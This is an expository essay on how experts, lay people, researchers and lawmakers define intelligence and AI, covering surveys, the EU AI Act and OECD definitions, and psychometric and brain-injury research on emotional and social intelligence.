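In 1921 the *Journal of Educational Psychology* asked experts to define intelligence and received fourteen replies. Lewis Terman defined it as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking", and Rudolf Pintner as the ability to adapt to fairly new situations in life (Sternberg, 1985, *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*). In 1986 the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked experts again. Those experts still considered learning and adapting important, but they also stressed understanding and controlling oneself (Sternberg and Kaufman, *Human Abilities*).

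Answers like these show how people use a word, and often what they want it for, but not whether the usage is sound, because a whole profession can share a poor definition. Common usage still matters to anyone who, like Pei Wang, wants a definition to stay fairly close to it.

### Lists that people write and lists that they tick

Sternberg and three colleagues published the best-known study of how people ordinarily use the word "intelligence" in 1981. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980) describes its three experiments. The researchers first asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts on intelligence and lay people who weren't students then rated the behaviours, including how typical each was of an ideally intelligent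 person. In the last experiment, lay people judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions.

The researchers used factor analysis to find groups of behaviours that people tended to rate alike. Laypeople's ratings produced three groups. The first, practical problem-solving, included reasoning well and seeing all sides of a problem. The second, verbal ability, included speaking clearly and conversing well. The third, social competence, included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and taking an interest in the world.

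Sternberg calls the experts' results similar to the public's. The experts also produced a verbal group and a problem-solving group, but their third group was practical intelligence, which was more about sizing up a situation and working out how to reach a goal. The study is therefore better evidence that the public counts social competence as part of intelligence than that experts do.

The social items are also partly about character. Admitting a mistake requires the ability to notice it, but mostly it requires willingness. Laypeople evidently include both what someone can do and what they tend to do in their idea of intelligence, so a test that followed their usage would have to cover how a system behaves after it gets something wrong, as well as how well it understands people.

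Mark Snyderman and Stanley Rothman instead gave experts a list of 13 descriptions and asked them to tick every one they considered an important element of intelligence. They sent the questionnaire to 1,020 psychologists, educational specialists and other social scientists in 1984, and 661 completed it. *Survey of Expert Opinion on Intelligence and Aptitude Testing* reported the results in 1987.

Forty years later, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked a similar question of 303 researchers, many of whom worked on language processing or machine learning. The two surveys used different wording, so the comparison is rough. Højer and colleagues also listed language understanding, creativity and consciousness, but let respondents interpret these terms and left them out of the main analysis.

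| Element in the 1984 survey | Experts who ticked it | Closest item in the 2024–25 survey | Researchers who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract thinking or reasoning | 99.3% | Reasoning | 83% |
| Problem-solving ability | 97.7% | Problem solving | 74% |
| Capacity to acquire knowledge | 96.0% | Knowledge acquisition | 79% |
| Memory | 80.5% | – | – |
| Adaptation to one's environment | 77.2% | Adaptability | 83% |
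| Mental speed | 71.7% | – | – |
| Linguistic competence | 71.0% | Language understanding | Not in main analysis |
| Mathematical competence | 67.9% | – | – |
| General knowledge | 62.4% | – | – |
| Creativity | 59.6% | Creativity | Not in main analysis |
| Sensory acuity | 24.4% | Perception | 63% |
| Goal-directedness | 24.0% | Goal achievement | 55% |
| Achievement motivation | 18.9% | – | – |

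In the later survey, 86 per cent of researchers ticked generalization, more than any other item. Planning got 70 per cent, interaction with an environment 45 and embodiment 23. Most researchers therefore agree that intelligence includes dealing with the unfamiliar, but few think it needs a body.

Neither list had a social or emotional item. The experts of 1984 could add their own elements, but no single addition came from more than 2 per cent of them. In the later survey, 35 of the 303 researchers suggested further criteria, among which social and emotional traits were prominent. These figures don't show how many would have ticked "understanding other people" if it had been on the list. People given a list tend to think about what is on it, whereas Sternberg's passers-by started with a blank page.

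Snyderman and Rothman did ask about emotion elsewhere in the questionnaire, as something that, like poor health, could distort the measurement of intelligence by affecting test scores. On a scale from 1 (of little importance) to 4 (very important), the experts rated anxiety 2.7 on average and emotional instability 2.5.

The experts also thought that existing tests didn't cover everything on the list. Of those who ticked adaptation to one's environment, 75 per cent said that the usual intelligence tests didn't measure it adequately, and 88 per cent of those who ticked creativity said the same. Giving an AI system a standard IQ test therefore leaves out things that most of these experts considered important. The experts were less divided about the structure of intelligence as the tests measure it, with 58 per cent choosing a general factor with more specific abilities beneath it and 13 per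 cent choosing entirely separate abilities.

In the later survey, about 71 per cent of researchers disagreed that the systems built on language models at the time were intelligent, and more of them called ants intelligent than called these systems intelligent. They answered between November 2024 and January 2025, before AI models solved several famous mathematical problems, so these results are out of date. The survey also found that 62 per cent thought no adequate test of intelligence existed, and that finding may stay accurate for longer.

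### Cleverness and responsibility in a Zambian village

Sternberg warns that the agreement he found is "culturally limited". For example, the experts supported mental speed as part of intelligence, but Sternberg and Kaufman point out that some cultures do not share the Western emphasis on it. Cultures also differ on the place of social responsibility in intelligence, which the psychologist Robert Serpell studied among Chewa people in rural eastern Zambia from the 1970s onwards.

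Serpell asked adults which of the children they knew they would choose for particular tasks, such as fetching help in an emergency, and why. The closest word to "intelligence" in their language is *nzelu*, which covers both *ku-chenjela* (roughly, cleverness) and *ku-tumikila* (roughly, responsibility). A child shows *ku-tumikila* when adults can trust them to do an errand properly. Villagers were wary of cleverness without responsibility, because a child might use it selfishly. Their judgements of the children agreed only weakly with the children's scores on cognitive tests.

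The agreement may be weak because the tests missed abilities that matter in the village, or because the adults were judging something that English speakers would call good sense or trustworthiness. *Nzelu* also covers wisdom, so the translation is loose. Serpell's work still shows that a community can have a useful, well-understood concept that joins cleverness to responsibility, so separating the two, as most AI tests do, looks like a choice rather than a fact about minds. It doesn't prove that Western psychologists define intelligence wrongly.

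An evaluator could assess something like *nzelu* by sending an AI agent on an errand. The errand might be to buy a train ticket for someone who forgot to mention that she uses a wheelchair, although her calendar makes it obvious. The evaluator would check whether the agent noticed the wheelchair, kept to the budget, and told her that it couldn't reserve a suitable seat.

### How researchers and policy documents define AI

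There is even less agreement about what "AI" means than about what intelligence means. *An empirical investigation on definitions of AI* (2024) examined a random sample of 45 definitions and found that they relied on five kinds of criteria: the ability to learn, likeness to humans, a state of "mind", the complexity of the problem, and success. There was no consensus on which were essential.

In *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Monett and Lewis (2018) hoped that a survey would help the field agree on a message. They asked professionals from several sectors to rate existing definitions of human and machine intelligence, and more than 500 replied. Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, was among the best received, which helped make it the subject of the 2020 debate in the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. The respondents had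 chosen to take part, so they probably cared more about defining machine intelligence than most people who work with AI. Their preference shows that Wang's idea has support well beyond its author, but it doesn't resolve the objections that Wang's critics raised.

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) is more useful here because it directly addresses whether AI is defined by a human standard. It sorts definitions from researchers and policy documents using Russell and Norvig's distinctions between thinking and acting, and between doing so humanly and rationally.

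Krafft and colleagues first surveyed 98 AI researchers. Only 18 wrote a definition of their own, and 72 per cent of those definitions used the rational standard. Because so few had written one, Krafft and colleagues asked 86 researchers in a second survey to choose among four sample definitions, and 65 per cent chose a rational one. They then examined 40 documents on AI policy and ethics from governments, companies and non-profit organisations. Fifteen made recommendations about AI without defining it. Of the definitions in the others, 57 per cent compared AI with human thought or behaviour. For example, a committee of the British House of Commons described AI as software that can "simulate elements of human behaviour such as learning, reasoning and classification".

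A cruder count gave the same result. The word "human" appeared in 62 per cent of the definitions in policy documents and 28 per cent of those from researchers.

The gap is real but may be narrower than it looks. One of the sample definitions that represented human behaviour describes AI as making computers do things that require intelligence when humans do them. This is the task reading. A policymaker who writes such a definition may have no interest in human-like machines and may just want a familiar way to say "difficult tasks".

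Krafft and colleagues worried that human-like definitions would draw regulators' attention to imagined future machines and away from systems already in use. Automated number-plate readers are a good example. In the first survey, 80 per cent of the researchers counted them as AI, but an earlier study had found that city officials did not. An official who judges by human likeness can easily overlook a camera on a police car. The concern about imagined machines is less convincing now, because systems that write, reason and converse somewhat as people do are in everyday use.

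Members of the public also picture AI in human form. Krafft and colleagues cite a British survey in which 622 people described AI. Of these, 261 mentioned computers doing things such as learning, deciding or thinking, and 155 treated AI as another word for robots.

### What people take as social intelligence in AI

Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 American adults in April 2026 what would make an AI system seem socially intelligent, a question none of these surveys asked. The 89 per cent who had interacted with an AI agent that seemed socially intelligent described what gave them that impression, and the rest described what would.

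Two of the researchers built categories from 20 of the answers and separately used them to sort 30 more. Their agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect. A language model sorted the remaining answers into the same categories, and the researchers audited the result. An answer could fall into several categories.

No single ability dominated. The most common was handling a conversation well (72 answers), for instance by adapting to what the other person says. Others were communicating in a humanlike way (63), understanding the current context (60), recognising emotions (59), expressing empathy (54), offering help unprompted (50) and being competent at the task (47). Only 19 people mentioned the agent expressing emotions of its own. Two said no AI agent could be socially intelligent, because they thought this required real feeling or understanding.

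So most of these people judged by behaviour. When they rated existing agents, 63.5 per cent agreed that the agents have social intelligence. This opinion was most closely associated with the belief that agents recognise emotions and respond to them appropriately, and least closely with the belief that agents act on their own intentions.

The participants had read a definition of social intelligence before they answered, which probably steered some of them, and the question assumed that social intelligence is a kind of intelligence. The study therefore can't show that people would include these abilities in intelligence unprompted, although Sternberg's results suggest that many would. The study also recorded users' impressions, and Mathur and colleagues point out that an agent can pass a test of social ability without its users noticing that ability, or impress users while failing the test.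 An evaluator who asked only users would give credit for a warm manner and might never discover that the agent had misunderstood them.

### Legal definitions

A legal definition has a narrower purpose, which is to settle who must obey a rule. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether whale oil was fish oil, because state law required the inspection of fish oil. A leading naturalist testified that whales are not fish, but the jury decided that the law covered whale oil. The verdict settled who had to pay the inspector's fee and did not change how zoologists classified whales.

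The most influential legal wording on AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. Its 2019 definition covered machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for "human-defined objectives". Krafft and colleagues recommended this definition because it covers existing systems without comparing them to people. In November 2023 the OECD's members revised it. An AI system is now one that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The new definition adds "content" to the list of outputs to cover systems that generate text and pictures, and it no longer requires people to have defined the objectives.

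The European Union borrowed most of this wording for Article 3(1) of its 2024 AI Act. In the United States, Congress listed five definitions in the defence authorisation act for the 2019 financial year, then used wording close to the OECD's first version in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

| Definition | Likeness to humans | Inference | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | No, though people set the objectives | Not mentioned | Yes, in varying degrees |
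| OECD, revised 2023 | No | Yes | Yes, in varying degrees |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | No | Yes | Yes, in varying degrees |
| US defence act for 2019 | Yes, in two of its five definitions | Not mentioned | In one of the five |
| US initiative act of 2020 | No, though people set the objectives | Yes, by a model | Only as automated analysis |

The American list of 2019 includes the main positions in the dispute. One of its definitions covers systems that solve tasks requiring "human-like perception, cognition, planning, learning, communication, or physical action", and another covers systems "designed to think or act like a human". A third is about acting rationally. A fourth covers systems that perform tasks "under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight", which comes close to defining AI by its ability to handle uncertainty. A system needs to meet only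 one of the five definitions. This suits a legislature that wants to leave nothing out, but a tester cannot work out from the list which ability to measure.

Both American definitions remain in use. In January 2025, President Trump's executive order on American leadership in AI used the 2020 definition, and in April the White House budget office used the older list in its instructions to federal agencies.

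In the EU, whether a system counts as AI depends largely on what "infers" means. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 treat inference as the feature that separates AI from simpler software. They accept two main ways of building a system that infers, which are machine learning and methods that reason from knowledge people have encoded. The system must have some independence from human involvement. It need not keep learning after release, because Article 3(1) says only that it "may" adapt.

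The Commission's examples of software that falls outside the definition include a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by fixed rules, without having learned from data, and a forecast that uses last week's average temperature. A chess program that had learned from millions of games would count as AI, so two equally strong programs could be classified differently.

The European boundary thus depends on how a system works, as the process reading does, but it doesn't require the system to work as a person does. An inspector who applies it needs to see how the developers built the program, but doesn't need to compare the program with a person. The boundary also departs from common usage, since people have called chess programs AI for decades. That would be a defect in a dictionary, but it may be an advantage in this law, because lawmakers didn't want to regulate every old program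 with fixed rules.

EU legislators avoided using human abilities as the standard, even for the most general systems. The AI Act describes a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. To make this definition workable, the Commission suggested in 2025 that a model would usually qualify if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations and it could generate language, or turn text into images or video. The number of calculations is easier to check than generality, but it measures what went into the model and gives little information about what the model can do.

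### Emotion recognition under EU law

None of these legal definitions includes emotional ability. The EU's AI Act treats one such ability, inferring people's emotions, as a source of risk. Article 5 bans AI systems that do this at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

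The legislators gave two main reasons. First, they doubted that such systems work reliably, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person doesn't always express an emotion the same way. This is a doubt about construct validity, because a system meant to detect anger may only be detecting a loud voice. Second, they were concerned about power, because an employee or pupil can't easily refuse. Better accuracy would address the doubt about reliability but not the concern about power, which it could make worse.

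The Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so under the Commission's guidelines the ban doesn't cover systems that infer a mood from the words of an email. The Act also doesn't count pain or tiredness as emotions, so a system may warn that a pilot is falling asleep.

Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is generally legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. It did not propose lifting the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it.

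Whether the clinic can legally use its AI phone system to detect anger depends on whose voice the system analyses. Detecting a caller's anger from his flat "Fine" is not banned, though the clinic would have to tell him about it. Using the same software to find out whether its receptionists were getting angry would be illegal.

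## Studies of people: ability tests, brain injury and group work

Surveys and laws show what people choose to call intelligence. Psychologists can find out whether people who reason well tend to read faces well, how a brain injury changes someone's judgement, and which groups solve problems best. These results can show how closely emotional and social abilities resemble the abilities that everyone already counts as intelligence, but they can't settle what the word should mean.

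### How test scores yield a general factor

The evidence for the general factor, *g*, is that people's scores on different mental tests nearly all correlate positively. A correlation of 0 means that two scores have no linear relation, and 1 means that they rise and fall together exactly. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that *g* explains the whole pattern. In his model, each score depends partly on *g* and partly on something peculiar to that test. A test's correlation with *g* is its *loading*, $\lambda$. If only *g* connects tests $i$ and $j$, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings:

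$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Suppose a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.8, a reading test 0.7, and a test of rotating shapes in one's head 0.6. The model then predicts correlations of 0.56 between vocabulary and reading, 0.48 between vocabulary and rotation, and 0.42 between reading and rotation. In practice, researchers measure the correlations among many tests, then use *factor analysis* to find the loadings that come closest to reproducing them.

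Sometimes *g* doesn't fully explain why two tests correlate. If vocabulary and reading correlated at 0.70 while most other pairs in the set fitted the model, 0.14 would remain unexplained, probably because a verbal ability helps with both tests but not with rotating shapes. Psychologists call this a *broad ability*, because it affects a whole family of tests. *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* (2016), by the psychologists Joel Schneider, John Mayer and Daniel Newman, recounts that Spearman resisted the idea for years, but by 1927 accepted that *g* couldn't explain everything and called the verbal ability his "hierarchy breaker".

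The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model puts *g* at the top, broad abilities beneath it, and narrow abilities such as spelling at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), acquired knowledge, working memory, visual processing and processing speed. There is no final count of the broad and narrow abilities; *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* gives about eight broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones, while *Integrating Hot and Cool Intelligences* gives 16 and more than 70. Researchers still disagree about whether *g* is something real in the mind or just a pattern in test scores.

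Factor analysis can find only abilities that somebody has tested. Most twentieth-century tests dealt with words, numbers, shapes and memory, so the near absence of emotional and social abilities from the CHC model is weak evidence that they aren't part of intelligence.

### What a new ability has to show

A new ability has to correlate with the established ones, or there is little reason to call it intelligence instead of a talent or a taste. But if the correlation is close to 1, the new tests are measuring an old ability under a new name. Bryan and Mayer (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences*, combined results from 60 articles and found that broad abilities correlated with one another at between 0.52 and 0.66 on average, depending on the method of calculation. The formula above gives correlations in this range for abilities with loadings on *g* of between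 0.72 and 0.81.

Schneider, Mayer and Newman add several other conditions. The ability must concern a clear range of problems and be testable with tasks that have right and wrong answers. Performance should improve as children grow up. Tests of the ability should correlate more highly with each other than with tests of anything else, and they should predict something that matters, beyond what existing tests predict.

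The requirement to predict something guards against what Raymond Cattell called "bloated specifics". A researcher who gave people ten slightly different tests of folding napkins would probably find a napkin-folding factor, but that factor would be unlikely to predict anything of interest. Even many widely accepted broad abilities explain only another 2 to 6 per cent of the differences in an outcome once researchers have taken *g* into account.

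The last condition is a link to brain systems that evolved to help people survive and reproduce. Schneider and his co-authors use it to exclude computer skills, which are too recent to have evolved. It is the only condition that can't apply to a machine, because machines have no such history. Mayer also helped to create the theory of emotional intelligence and its best-known test, so he stood to benefit from conditions that emotional intelligence could meet. But most of the conditions are standard in the field, and psychologists had already used some of them to reject an earlier candidate.

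That candidate was social intelligence, which the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed in 1920. The first tests of it were hard to tell apart from tests of verbal ability and predicted little that ordinary tests didn't. By 1960 Lee Cronbach had concluded that the research was fruitless, but later work by J. P. Guilford persuaded him to reconsider.

### Tests of emotional intelligence and their answer keys

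Peter Salovey and John Mayer introduced their theory of emotional intelligence in 1990. They later divided it into four branches (perceiving, using, understanding and managing emotions), and the usual definition comes from this division. With David Caruso they developed the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which has 141 questions. The test asks people, for example, to name the emotion in a photograph of a face or to say how a person's feelings would change after an event. Someone frustrated that a friend is late may become concerned on learning that the friend has had an accident.

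Deciding which answers are correct is difficult. Under *consensus scoring*, an answer earns credit according to how many people chose it. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso came to prefer a consensus of experts for the MSCEIT, so that if 81 per cent of the experts chose an answer, anyone else who chose it scored 0.81. Consensus scoring, especially when based on a general consensus, may mark down an unusually perceptive person who notices something that most people miss. It would also suit a language model, which learns from text what people usually say about feelings.

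*Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) describes a revised test with a stricter answer key. Eight psychologists received manuals summarising the research on each branch of emotional intelligence, chose answers and discussed their disagreements. The developers discarded questions the experts couldn't agree on, then gave the new test, which is a third shorter, to 3,000 people. The test includes short videos of faces, sketches of postures, and stories in which the test-taker chooses an effective way to bring about a particular feeling.

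Basing the correct answers on research and discussion is better than basing them on a majority vote. But some emotional situations have no clear best answer, and a test that drops every disputed question leaves them out. Mayer and colleagues include employees of the company that publishes the test, so independent studies of it will be stronger evidence than the developers' own.

Critics also objected that most of the evidence for emotional intelligence came from one test, the original MSCEIT. In *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence?*, Simonet, Miller and colleagues (2021) used a different test, the Geneva Emotional Competence Test, which has videos with sound and questions set in workplaces. They found that skill at regulating one's own emotions was largely independent of general ability. This weakens the case for counting that skill as part of intelligence, because a new ability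 should be related to the other mental abilities.

### Whether emotional intelligence fits among the broad abilities

*Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence* (MacCann, Joseph and colleagues, 2014) reports the most direct test of whether emotional intelligence belongs in the CHC model. In the study, 688 university and community college students took three tests of each of five established abilities: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval from memory. They also took two tests each of perceiving, understanding and managing emotions.

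The researchers compared several models of the scores. In one, a single ability accounted for all the scores. Another had eight separate but correlated abilities, three of them emotional. In a hierarchical model, the emotional tests formed one broad ability beneath *g*, alongside the other five. In a *bifactor* model, *g* and the narrower abilities each affected the test scores directly.

The hierarchical model and the model with eight abilities both fitted the scores adequately. Simonet and colleagues report errors of 0.062 for the hierarchical model, 0.064 for the eight-ability model and 0.072 for the bifactor model, on a common measure where 0 is a perfect fit. The difference between the first two is far too small to show whether emotional intelligence is one ability or three. In the hierarchical model, though, emotional intelligence had a loading of 0.80 on *g*, as one would expect of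 a broad ability.

Edwin Locke argued in *Why emotional intelligence is an invalid concept* (2005) that emotional intelligence is not a form of intelligence, because noticing one's feelings is mostly a matter of turning one's attention inwards. He thought the defensible part of the concept was ordinary intelligence applied to emotions. The loading of 0.80 partly supports him, since it means that *g* accounts for 64 per cent (0.80 squared) of the differences between people in the emotional factor. But *g* does not account for the other 36 per cent, and the established broad abilities overlap with *g* to a similar degree. Excluding emotional intelligence because of this overlap would mean excluding visual processing too.

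In *Rumors of the Death of Emotional Intelligence in Organizational Behavior*, Neal Ashkanasy and Catherine Daus replied to Locke and two other critics. They defended emotional intelligence as a difference in how people perceive, understand and manage emotions. This definition is much narrower than the popular ones, which add optimism and motivation. Locke's complaint about breadth applies mainly to the popular definitions.

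In later meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, emotional intelligence looks less like the other abilities. Bryan and Mayer (2021), in *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?*, combined 87 studies of 24,627 people. They sorted abilities into those that concern people (emotional, social and "personal" intelligence, which is reasoning about personality), those that concern things (such as numbers and shapes) and a mixed group that includes vocabulary and reading. The average correlations, corrected for unreliable tests, were as follows.

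| | People | Mixed | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| **Mixed** | | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| **Things** | | | 0.74 |

Abilities that concern people are clearly not redundant, since they correlate with abilities that concern things at only 0.29, but it is doubtful whether they belong to intelligence. Emotional intelligence correlated with abilities that concern things at between 0.17 and 0.29, far below the usual range of 0.52 to 0.66. If those abilities load at about 0.80 on *g*, a correlation of 0.29 implies a loading of about 0.36 for emotional intelligence, less than half the loading MacCann and colleagues found.

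Differences in method probably explain part of the gap. MacCann's team estimated what several emotional tests had in common, whereas many of the pooled studies compared one narrow test with another, each with its own quirks. But method can't explain the whole gap, because abilities that concern things rather than people correlated with one another at 0.74 in the same meta-analysis.

The branches of emotional intelligence also differ in how closely they relate to general intelligence. In 2019 Sally Olderbak and colleagues combined results from more than 15,000 people and found that understanding emotions correlated with fluid and acquired intelligence at 0.43, while the correlation was only about 0.20 for perceiving, using and managing emotions. Understanding is the branch most like reasoning, and it has the best claim to be counted with the other abilities. They found no sign that emotional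 intelligence is more closely related to acquired knowledge than to fluid reasoning. *An Examination of Ability Emotional Intelligence* found that the scores of 188 students were related mainly to acquired knowledge, but the larger analysis outweighs it.

Social intelligence fits even less well. In the 2021 meta-analysis, its correlation with emotional intelligence was just 0.23, no higher than its correlation with abilities that concern things. Unreliable tests may partly explain this, since some social intelligence tests date from the 1930s. Until better tests show otherwise, there is little basis for a single "emotional and social" score, even for people.

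In a 2020 meta-analysis of school and university results, MacCann and others found that ability tests of emotional intelligence explained another 1.7 per cent of the differences in performance after allowing for intelligence and personality. Tests of understanding emotions alone explained another 3.9 per cent, and tests of managing emotions 3.6 per cent. These effects are small, but similar in size to those of other broad abilities.

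### Gardner's multiple intelligences

In 1983 the psychologist Howard Gardner proposed a more radical change, arguing that people have several fairly independent intelligences, including linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical and bodily ones. Two others are *interpersonal* intelligence, for understanding other people, and *intrapersonal* intelligence, for understanding oneself. His evidence came more from brain injuries, child prodigies, evolution and the skills that different cultures value than from test scores.

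If the intelligences were independent, tests of them should barely correlate. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon checked this in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of eight intelligences. They found a large general factor. The linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalistic and interpersonal tests all loaded substantially on it, while the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests had lower loadings. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* also describes the results of testing the theory as less than supportive.

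Gardner objects that short tests favour people who are good with words and logic, whatever the tests are supposed to measure. He may be right about some of them, but the objection leaves his theory with little support from tests. His claim that dealing with people takes intelligence doesn't require the intelligences to be independent of one another. If anything, the interpersonal tests' substantial loading on the general factor supports it.

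### Brain injury and the card game

A brain injury can impair some abilities while sparing others that normally go with them. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, EVR, who had lost part of the front of his brain in an operation to remove a tumour. He still did very well on intelligence tests, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt in a business venture that others had warned him against, and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Damasio and Jeffrey Saver later gave him tests of social reasoning, in which he had to think of ways to handle awkward situations and predict the consequences. His answers were normal or better.

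Damasio suspected that such patients lacked the feelings that steer other people's choices. In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a game, now known as the Iowa gambling task, that reproduced the patients' difficulties in the laboratory. Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card brings a gain, and some also bring a penalty. Nobody tells the players the pay-offs or how long the game will last, so at first they face uncertainty rather than known risks.

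| Deck | Gain per card | Penalties per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and then moved towards C and D. Patients with damage to the *ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, kept choosing more often from A and B, although they lost money overall.

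In a 1997 follow-up, Bechara and colleagues measured how much ten healthy players and six patients sweated during the game, and stopped it at intervals to ask what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck, and to avoid the bad decks, while they still could not say that anything was wrong with those decks. Seven of the ten eventually worked out which decks were bad and why. The other three never did but still chose well. The patients never sweated before choosing, and three of them kept choosing from the bad decks even though they could explain which ones were bad.

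Damasio inferred that feelings guide people's choices. According to his *somatic marker hypothesis*, the body's reactions to past gains and losses come to mark options as good or bad, and these signals can steer a person towards the better option before conscious reasoning does.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland challenged this in 2004, arguing that the original questions were too general to reveal what players knew. A cautious player asked to "tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" might say "not much". Maia and McClelland instead asked players to rate each deck and estimate their average win or loss from it. Players who chose well nearly always had enough conscious knowledge to explain their choices. They reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it.

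Another problem is the order of the cards. The bad decks begin with large gains and no penalties, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the decks so that the penalties came early, and patients with ventromedial damage then played as well as healthy people. The patients may therefore have struggled in the original game because they had trouble unlearning a preference, which doesn't obviously need to be explained by feeling.

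It is still true that people with this kind of damage can do well on intelligence tests and yet choose badly, sometimes against what they say they know. But the evidence from this game doesn't support the claim that feelings guide healthy players before they know anything, because sweating before a bad choice might just as well result from knowing that the choice is bad.

The patients' cases are still a strong reason not to rely on written tests. EVR could describe a sensible way to handle a situation but failed to act sensibly in his own life. An evaluator who asks an AI system what someone ought to do should also put the system in that situation and watch what it does. The studies don't show that a machine needs feelings to choose well, since even in people something other than a lack of feeling may cause the same failure.

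Other studies of brain injury bear more directly on whether emotional intelligence is separate from general intelligence. In 2009 Frank Krueger and colleagues gave the MSCEIT to Vietnam veterans with head wounds. Damage to the ventromedial area was associated with lower scores for understanding and managing emotions, and damage higher up and towards the side with lower scores for perceiving and using them. But in 2014 Aron Barbey and colleagues studied 152 patients with brain injuries and found that emotional and general intelligence depended on many of the same regions. Together these findings suggest that the two kinds of intelligence overlap but are partly separate, as the test scores also suggest.

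### Toddlers and apes

Comparing species can also show what is distinctive about human intelligence. Nicholas Humphrey thought that dealing with others drove its evolution. If so, people might differ most from apes in social tasks. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested the related idea that humans evolved special social skills for learning from the people around them. They gave the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 preschool children aged about two and a half.

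The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, judging quantities and understanding cause and effect. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating and working out what someone intended. In one social task, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children copied the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it.

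| | Physical tasks | Social tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | About 35% |
| Orangutans | 59% | About 35% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks but got about twice as many of the social tasks right. If toddlers differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, they should have done better on both.

The main weakness is that humans ran all the tests, so the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from and communicate with another species. The apes lived in sanctuaries and were used to people, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Some of the gap in social scores may therefore reflect how well the apes understood humans. This objection applies less to the physical results, which are also the more surprising half of the finding.

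The study gives a good reason to include social abilities in a definition that uses humans as the standard, because leaving them out would omit much of what sets a two-year-old child apart from a chimpanzee. It gives less support for including them in a definition meant to cover every possible mind, because a skill can be distinctively human without being essential to intelligence.

### Groups that work well together

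A person with social skills may also make other people more effective. In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues examined this by testing groups the way psychologists test individuals. They put 699 people into 192 groups of two to five and gave each group tasks including puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiating over limited resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of their two studies a single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variation. This factor, which they called *c* for collective intelligence, also predicted how well groups did at a more complex task, such as playing draughts against a computer.

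The intelligence of the members correlated only weakly with *c*, at 0.15 for their average score and 0.19 for the highest score in the group. The correlation with average *social sensitivity* was higher, at 0.26. The researchers measured this with a test called Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people see photographs of eyes and choose the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking tended to score lower on *c*, with a correlation of −0.41.

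Critics questioned both the factor and its explanation. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed the published data in 2017 and found only weak support for a single factor. They pointed out that groups whose members make little effort will do badly at everything, which makes unrelated tasks correlate. In the same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three studies, with 312 people, in which the members' individual intelligence accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Scores on the eyes test correlated with individual intelligence and explained almost none of the remaining differences.

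In 2021 Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and the way a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor cite this analysis in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (2021) as showing that social perceptiveness and the way a group interacts are strong predictors.

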